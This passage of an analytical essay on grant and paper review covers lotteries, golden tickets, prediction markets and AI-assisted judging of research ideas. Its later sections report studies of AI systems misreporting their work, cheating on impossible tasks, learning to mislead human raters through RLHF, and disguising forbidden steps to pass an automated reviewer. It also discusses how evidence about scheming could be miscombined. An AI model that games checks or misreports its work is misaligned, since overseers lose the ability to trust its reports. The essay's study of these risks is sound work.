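These results measure reliability, so discussion may still have improved the panels' decisions. But if it had brought every panel closer to the applications' true quality, it should also have brought the panels closer to one another. An earlier Finnish trial by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) found no benefit either. It randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which both judged the same 65 proposals. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that the panels agreed no better after discussion than the averages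 of their members' earlier scores did.

Neither trial tested a panel whose members share facts and then score in private. Such a panel might use the biologist's knowledge without letting one remark from the chair change three scores. The case for discussion is strongest when a member can show the others something they can check, as in the laboratory groups that solved logic puzzles.

### Drawing lots

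Luck already plays a large part in deciding which proposals near the funding line succeed. Wang describes an Australian analysis by Graves and colleagues (2011), who simulated different reviewers judging 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59% missed out in some of the simulations. A partial lottery makes this luck explicit. The funder typically accepts the best proposals, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest.

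The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) tried drawing lots to break ties in a fellowship programme from 2018 to 2020 and has allowed it in all its schemes since 2021. SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* explains that someone puts each proposal's number in a capsule and draws the capsules from a clear bowl while being filmed. In March 2021, lots affected only nine of the 278 proposals in mathematics, natural sciences and engineering, so the draw can hardly have changed the overall quality of what the SNSF funded.

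Funders have to decide which proposals are close enough to enter the draw. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2022) propose making this decision with a statistical model that estimates how uncertain each proposal's rank is. A draw limited to proposals with close scores loses little quality. Suppose two proposals' scores are a tenth of a standard deviation apart and the scores have a reliability of 0.2. The higher-scoring proposal is then better by only about 0.045 standard deviations on average, and choosing by coin toss loses half of that.

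The same calculation shows why a lottery can't be expected to raise the average quality of funded work as long as scores contain some information about quality. It could do so only if lower-scored proposals near the funding line tended to be better, for instance because reviewers strongly penalised novelty. Even then, it would not help novel proposals scored too low to enter the draw.

The British Academy, which supports research in the humanities and social sciences in the UK, uses a wider lottery for grants of up to £10,000. Since 2022 its assessors have only checked whether an application is good enough, and the academy then chooses at random among the roughly 60% that pass. In the 2025–26 round it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If the usual share passed, each application in the lottery had roughly a one in three chance.

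The British Academy has extended its trial of partial randomisation to 2028, partly because applicants and winners have become more diverse. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards before the change, compared with 19% and 17% afterwards. The gap was two percentage points in both periods, so the rise in awards seems to come mainly from a change in who applied. Attracting people who had assumed they would lose may be valuable in itself, but it doesn't show that the academy now chooses better among applicants.

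It is also unclear whether the new check saves assessors' time, as the academy hoped. Applications have risen by about 70%, and someone still has to read each one. Unless the new check takes less than about 60% as long as the old assessment, assessors as a group now do more work. The academy says it needs more time to learn what research the grants produce.

#### Is a lottery fair?

Some people object that a career should not depend on a draw. Matthias Egger, then president of the SNSF's research council, replied that the SNSF draws lots only between equally good projects, and that a blind choice is then the fairest. This argument supports the Swiss draw better than the British Academy's, because applications that pass a threshold can still differ a lot in quality. In an interview with Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025), the academy's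 head reported greater acceptance among rejected applicants.

In lotteries, too, a small change in score can greatly change an applicant's chance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two grants. Proposal 8 wins outright, and proposals 6 and 7 draw lots for the other grant. If one reviewer raises proposal 5's score by a point, it joins the draw, and its chance rises from zero to one in three. Using real scores from the SNSF and two machine-learning conferences, the researchers found that a one-point change in a single review could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3.

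The researchers suggest making an applicant's chance of a grant rise steadily with their score. Four applicants competing for two grants might have chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If the chance rises more gradually, each review matters less, but weaker proposals win more of the grants. The researchers have tested this only on past scores. An ordinary ranking is harsher than any of these lotteries, because one point can move an applicant from certain rejection to certain success.

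### Letting one reviewer decide

A lottery among proposals near the funding line doesn't help a proposal that most reviewers dislike, but a "golden ticket" lets one reviewer fund it whatever the others think. In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani (2026) explains that each reviewer has one ticket per call, intended for exceptional work that the panel might overlook because it is risky, innovative or niche. The Villum Experiment, a Danish programme, has used golden tickets since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its budget request for 2027.

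The tickets could be used on many proposals. In Swiss data that Wang cites, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding line. But a lone high score may be an error. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal 8, 4, 4 and 4, and another 6, 6, 6 and 5. One reviewer strongly favours the first, but the second has the higher average (5.75 compared with 5).

Wang tested which kind of selection rule works better, using 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference had rejected. He identified the papers each rule would have accepted if the conference had taken 10% more papers each year, then measured how often other researchers cited them over the next two years.

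| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One reviewer far above the rest | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The last rule adjusts for the average score, so it isolates the lone reviewer's enthusiasm, which was no more useful than drawing lots. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair had the same average score, but only one had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The papers with such a reviewer did about as well as those without one. One would expect this if reviewers' scores mostly scatter at random around a paper's quality. The result also gives little support to the idea that funders should look for proposals that divide reviewers.

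Supporters of golden tickets can object that nobody in this study used one. A reviewer with a single ticket might use it because of something they know that isn't reflected in the scores. The tickets are also meant to find rare breakthroughs, which can be hidden in an average. In addition, Wang could trace citations for only 70% of the papers. He accepts these limits, and also notes that programme directors at ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, tend to fund proposals that reviewers disagree about, with no significant drop in projects' short-term performance.

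Villum's records could provide a better test, but the published study relies on interviews and surveys about risk. Comparing Villum with other programmes would not isolate the ticket's effect, because Villum also hides applicants' names, as CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* explains. For now, a funder with money for a few more projects has better evidence for choosing those with the next-highest average scores than for using tickets.

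### Betting on replications

Repeating a published experiment gives researchers a firmer criterion for checking forecasts. In a prediction market, people might trade a contract that pays €1 if the replication succeeds. A price of 70 cents then suggests that the traders as a group see about a 70% chance of success. Someone who knows of a flaw in the original study can profit by betting that the replication will fail, even if nobody has asked for their opinion.

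Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran prediction markets on psychology studies, and Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled the results of several such projects. Market prices predicted better than chance which findings would replicate. Simple surveys of the participants did almost as well, so much of the benefit seems to come from averaging the answers of many informed people.

A market's share of correct predictions can overstate how well it separates good studies from bad ones. *AI-Augmented Peer Review and Scientific Productivity* (Han, 2026) cites a large project in which researchers successfully replicated only 36% of 100 psychology studies. A forecaster who predicted failure every time would have been right 64% of the time without distinguishing between the studies at all. Replication is also an imperfect test of whether a finding is real. If a replication has an 80% chance of detecting a real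 effect, one real finding in five will fail to replicate.

Traders may only be noticing weak statistics in the original paper, which a simple rule could also catch. If so, markets are less necessary, but peer reviewers still missed useful warning signs. The greater difficulty is extending the method to grants. A replication gives a result soon enough to pay the traders, but people might never agree on how to settle a contract on whether a proposal will matter in twenty years. Findings can also replicate without being important, and a market on replication would favour safe, dull ones.

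### AI comments on reviews

Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial on thousands of reviews at ICLR 2025. An AI system privately suggested improvements to reviewers whose comments were vague, unprofessional or apparently mistaken about the paper. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, but many revised their reviews, which became longer. Researchers who did not know which version was which judged the revised reviews more informative, and authors and reviewers wrote more to each other afterwards.

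A review can improve without making the decision more accurate. Suppose a reviewer writes only that a paper is "not new", and the AI system asks which earlier work the paper repeats. The reviewer may find that no such work exists and raise the score, correcting a mistake. Or the reviewer may defend the same score with three more sentences, which would help the author understand the rejection but not make it more accurate. To check whether the feedback improved decisions, the organisers could compare the later success of accepted and rejected papers in the two groups. If it did, the gap should be wider among papers whose reviewers received feedback.

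Han makes a more sweeping claim, based on an index of how well equipped countries are for AI-assisted review. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 18% to 25% higher scientific productivity. But the index includes computing infrastructure and the general use of AI in research, either of which could raise output without any change to peer review. The study also begins in 2000, long before reviewers could use language models, and doesn't measure whether journals or funders chose better work.

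Han also cites an analysis in which up to 39% of AI-generated comments overlapped with those of human reviewers. This suggests that AI systems can notice some of the same problems, but a system could also match reviewers by repeating their mistakes.

### What evaluating does to evaluators

Most of these procedures still require people to read proposals, which leaves them less time to come up with their own ideas. Reviewing may also encourage a critical way of thinking that makes it harder to invent things. *Crowding-Out or Crowding-In?*, a study in *Management Science*, tested this with records from a manufacturer with more than 90,000 employees. Staff had submitted 185,681 ideas, such as a less wasteful way to cut metal sheets, and 12,069 employees had evaluated them.

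Evaluators were about three times as likely to submit an idea of their own on a day when they evaluated someone else's as on the day before, and the effect lasted about two weeks. The ideas they submitted in the week after an evaluation were 19% more valuable, though no more novel. They typically proposed a different solution to the problem they had just read about. The effect was stronger when the topic was unfamiliar, and a heavy workload weakened it but did not reverse it.

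The firm did not assign evaluations at random, and employees could choose when to do them, so some may have set aside a day for ideas of both kinds. The researchers used several statistical checks to address this and got similar results. A suggestion about metal sheets is also much quicker to read than a grant application, so reviewing may be a greater burden for scientists.

A further problem in grant review is that a scientist who thinks of a better solution after reading a confidential proposal becomes the applicant's competitor. The scientist may then have to choose between dropping a good idea and using what the applicant wrote in confidence. The firm, by contrast, benefits when an evaluator thinks of a better solution, whoever submitted the original idea.

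## Judging research and proposals produced by AI

Reviewers used to receive a limited number of proposals because each took so long to write. In the experiment reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers spent an average of five and a half hours each writing one proposal. An AI system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics.

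Most of the AI system's ideas repeated earlier ones, which left only about 200 different ideas on each topic. Giving each of these three half-hour reviews would still take 300 hours per topic. Carrying them all out would take about 20,000 hours per topic, at the pace of a later experiment that tried some of them.

De Freitas and colleagues describe people as the bottleneck, because AI multiplies the ideas that reach a firm but people still have to screen them. AI-written ideas are also fluent and well organised whatever their merit, so evaluators who take polish as a sign of quality will accept more bad ones. A firm can reduce this problem by having a model rewrite every submission in the same style before anyone scores it. Si and colleagues did this, and experts in a small test were right only half the time when they tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones.

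Software can also help people decide which submissions to read carefully. De Freitas and colleagues cite work by Kireyev and colleagues (2025) on 153 contests with more than 74,000 submissions. Using a model that combined experts' past ratings with a language model's ratings, reviewers could have found every finalist the sponsors chose while reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions than if they had worked down a list sorted by the experts' average score. Most of the saving came from weighting the experts' ratings better, and little came from the language model. Because the model was tested against the sponsors' own choices, we cannot tell from these contests whether it would have found a good idea that the sponsors overlooked.

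### Ideas before and after execution

In the 2024 experiment, 79 experts reviewed the ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. All the ideas were about prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 compared with 4.84 out of 10) and about as good overall. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 had thought of theirs on the spot.

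Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10). They showed no sign of penalising novelty. If anything, they may have been too easily impressed by ideas that would not work.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having 43 researchers carry out one idea each; 24 of the ideas came from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers could choose a topic but not an idea. They spent 103 hours on average, and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. New reviewers then judged the resulting papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

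| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas after execution | AI ideas as proposals | AI ideas after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. For most measures, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly related to its score after execution.

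Luck probably exaggerated the fall in the AI ideas' scores somewhat. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the earlier experiment. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.8, slightly below the 5.1 for all the human ideas. If rating errors caused some of the gap between the two groups, it would have narrowed on a second rating anyway. But the AI ideas fell to 4.1, well below 5.5, so luck cannot explain the whole drop.

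Reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. When they read a proposal, they often assumed the method would work, and one admitted that the result was "pretty hard to predict". Once they had results, they noticed when a method barely improved on a simple alternative, cost too much to run or had not been compared with a strong competitor. Some AI proposals had also impressed reviewers by including experiments that were too expensive. Six of them called for people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead. Leaving out these six did not change the conclusion.

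Language models have improved a lot since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison between human and AI ideas is probably outdated. The finding that reviewers had difficulty predicting results is less likely to be outdated, because the reviewers were experts and the proposals were detailed.

### Predicting which idea will work

Experts can struggle even when they only have to pick the better of two ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods compared in published AI papers. They counted a method as better if it won on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores). For each of 45 pairs, five experts on the topic spent about nine minutes each predicting which method was better. The majority was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen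 with hindsight, raised accuracy to just 60%.

Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, so the experts' mistakes look mostly like noise. There was also some sign of bias, since people often preferred the more mathematical idea when it was the worse one.

Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's language models, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. It chose correctly in 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%). Someone guessing would do that well only about 4% of the time, but the model's lead of seven pairs over the experts is too small to show how much better it is. Its 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 test pairs is stronger evidence of its skill. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models did no better than guessing.

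Published papers are an unusual sample, because researchers seldom publish a new method that failed. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the model on unpublished ideas from the execution experiment, each paired with an existing method. It was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%), which is encouraging, though someone guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains smaller models on the same kind of task, to shortlist ideas before anyone runs an experiment.

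These models learned from measured results. De Freitas and colleagues recommend this where possible, because a model that learns from a panel's past decisions will copy the panel's prejudices and apply them to far more ideas.

AI judges have done less well at matching experts' opinions of proposals. In the 2024 experiment, Si and colleagues tested whether AI judges could tell the ideas that reviewers had scored in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. The best AI judge was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One half of the reviewers agreed with the other half only 56.1% of the time, so an AI judge had little agreement to match. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66% of the time at NeurIPS in 2021 and 72% at ICLR in 2024.

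*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about novelty. The study extracted 1,381 ideas from these papers and had language models score each idea's novelty and explain the score. The models' explanations resembled the reviewers', but their scores often differed considerably from the reviewers' scores. A convincing explanation from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right.

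### Scores, experiments and arguments

How well people can check research produced by AI depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith (2025) divides alignment research into work scored by a number, normal science and conceptual research. People can judge the first kind, such as making a model give fewer harmful answers on a test, by its score. In normal science no single number is enough, but researchers have established methods for running, criticising and repeating experiments. Conceptual research, such as working out what could go wrong with systems more capable than any that exist, relies mainly on argument, and experts often disagree about which arguments are good.

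Carlsmith also distinguishes judging an output from judging its source. Someone who can't check a long calculation may still trust the answer because it came from a reliable calculator. In the same way, people could examine how developers trained an AI that does research, look for signs of dishonesty and test it on questions with known answers. This is most useful when an output is too hard to check directly. But people then have to assume that a system that does well on questions they can check will do equally well on questions they can't.

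Numerical scores can mislead even in programming, where checking is supposed to be easy. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems with automated tests that check solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that AI models had often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or one in six of the whole set, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which could raise their scores without any improvement in skill.

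### How AI research could mislead its reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues argue that plans like Leike's, which rely on AI systems to do alignment research, could go badly wrong even if none of those systems is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps people estimate how likely the next generation is to be scheming. Researchers can't safely test this by giving the new system a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it reveals about behaviour in more dangerous situations. This is a hard-to-supervise task. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate how badly people can judge such tasks with the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in an "aether" that carried light, although they had no good evidence for it.

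Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. As Wentworth argued, this also rewards answers that fool people, so the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an early experiment, found that after training on human feedback, models became better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at getting the answer right.

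More recent systems also misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to change as people give AI systems tasks that are harder to check.

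AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not. For example, an AI system might write a test for scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The mistake is easy to correct, but a reviewer who looks for typical human errors could miss it. People may also be unable to follow some of the AI's arguments at all.

Finally, someone has to combine the evidence, and they can get this wrong even if every individual paper is sound. Suppose a model is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each report a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 that it is not scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rest on the same mistaken assumption, which would make their results just as likely for a scheming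 model. The odds are then only about 10 to 1, and further papers that share the assumption could barely raise them.

Reviewers of human research also make the same mistakes as one another, as in the scoring models described earlier. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will be worse with AI, because many copies of one system may write the papers and there will be far more papers to read. In most fields, later experiments would eventually expose the mistakes, but with a dangerous AI system, people may discover the mistake only after they have released the system.

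This is a good argument against treating reviewers' approval as proof of safety. It is less conclusive about how AI research compares with human research, because human scientists also learn to write what reviewers approve of. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect AI's errors to be harder to spot, but they cite no experiment that compares the two kinds of research after equally careful review.

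### Starting with failures that tests can measure

One reply is to start with easier empirical work. Carlsmith hopes AI can first speed up research that experiments can check, and that this research will then help people automate conceptual work safely. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that we can rely on success at easier tasks carrying over to harder ones, since nobody can confirm that it has without a way to grade the harder tasks.

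In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents as researchers on the easier kind of work. The study was partly by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covered ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. They proposed ways to train a small model, tried each for about half an hour, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

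For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was far from equal. The human researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so the optimizer's curse inflates it. The scoring also multiplied the improvements on three to five benchmarks together before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero even if it did well on all the others. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction,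 which the researchers had no chance to make.

The AI methods held up in further tests. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on larger models and mostly reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations. These results make it unlikely that the gains were only luck or overfitting to particular tests.

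The agents could test so many ideas that they did not have to recognise a good one in advance. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in Claude usage, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. In another 30 runs, agents that started from one of the human ideas did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Human judgement about where to begin seems to have added little here, although both sets of agents had read a survey of the same research literature.

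Easy testing also caused problems. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past an automated reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts.

The agents also explored a narrow range of ideas. 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. When Chen and colleagues added an AI judge that rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the winning method performed much better in simulated conversations about power seeking but worse in those about sycophancy. Requiring novelty was therefore worth trying, but someone still had to test whether it helped.

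This is good evidence that AI can find useful methods when people have already agreed on how to measure success. But Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about failures that no benchmark measures, which this evidence does not address. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to work where such failures occur, and that people would still choose or build the benchmarks. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that more capable AI would not be enough to automate alignment research, because the main barriers are structural and progress depends on building institutional capacity.

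### Debate and explanations

AI may also help people judge research. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. If one system makes a long argument with a flawed step, the other can point it out, so the judge may need to check only that step.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge disputed factual claims about Covid-19. People were more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after consulting a single one. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream views about the pandemic than for sceptics. The debaters could cite evidence that scientists had already gathered on these claims, but they would have less evidence to cite in a debate about an untested research proposal.

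Bowkis and colleagues accept that debate could help by breaking a difficult question into easier ones, but they doubt that existing methods can produce a sound safety assessment. Someone must still decide how relevant each experiment is, and experts may disagree. Debate also works most naturally for a chain of deductions, where one false step defeats the argument. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain results, and a judge who found no fault in any of the ten papers in the earlier example could still be far too confident.

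One proposal is to test methods of AI-assisted judgement on questions that specialists can answer and other people cannot. If AI assistance helps non-specialists reach the specialists' answers, it has improved their judgement. But the test would count any mistake the specialists share as a correct answer, so researchers would also need questions with independently known answers, such as the outcomes of completed projects that the AI has not seen.

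Hearing from only one AI system can make people less careful. De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment by Lane and colleagues (2026) in which evaluators received AI recommendations to pass or reject submissions. Evaluators made better decisions with unexplained recommendations than they did alone. Adding a written explanation made them follow the recommendations more often, especially those to reject, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. They also examined the submissions less closely, and the effect was strongest for borderline cases.

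De Freitas and colleagues therefore suggest withholding the explanations when people screen ideas. They also propose having AI write the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it, because evaluators tend to pay more attention to an idea's risks than to its possible benefits.
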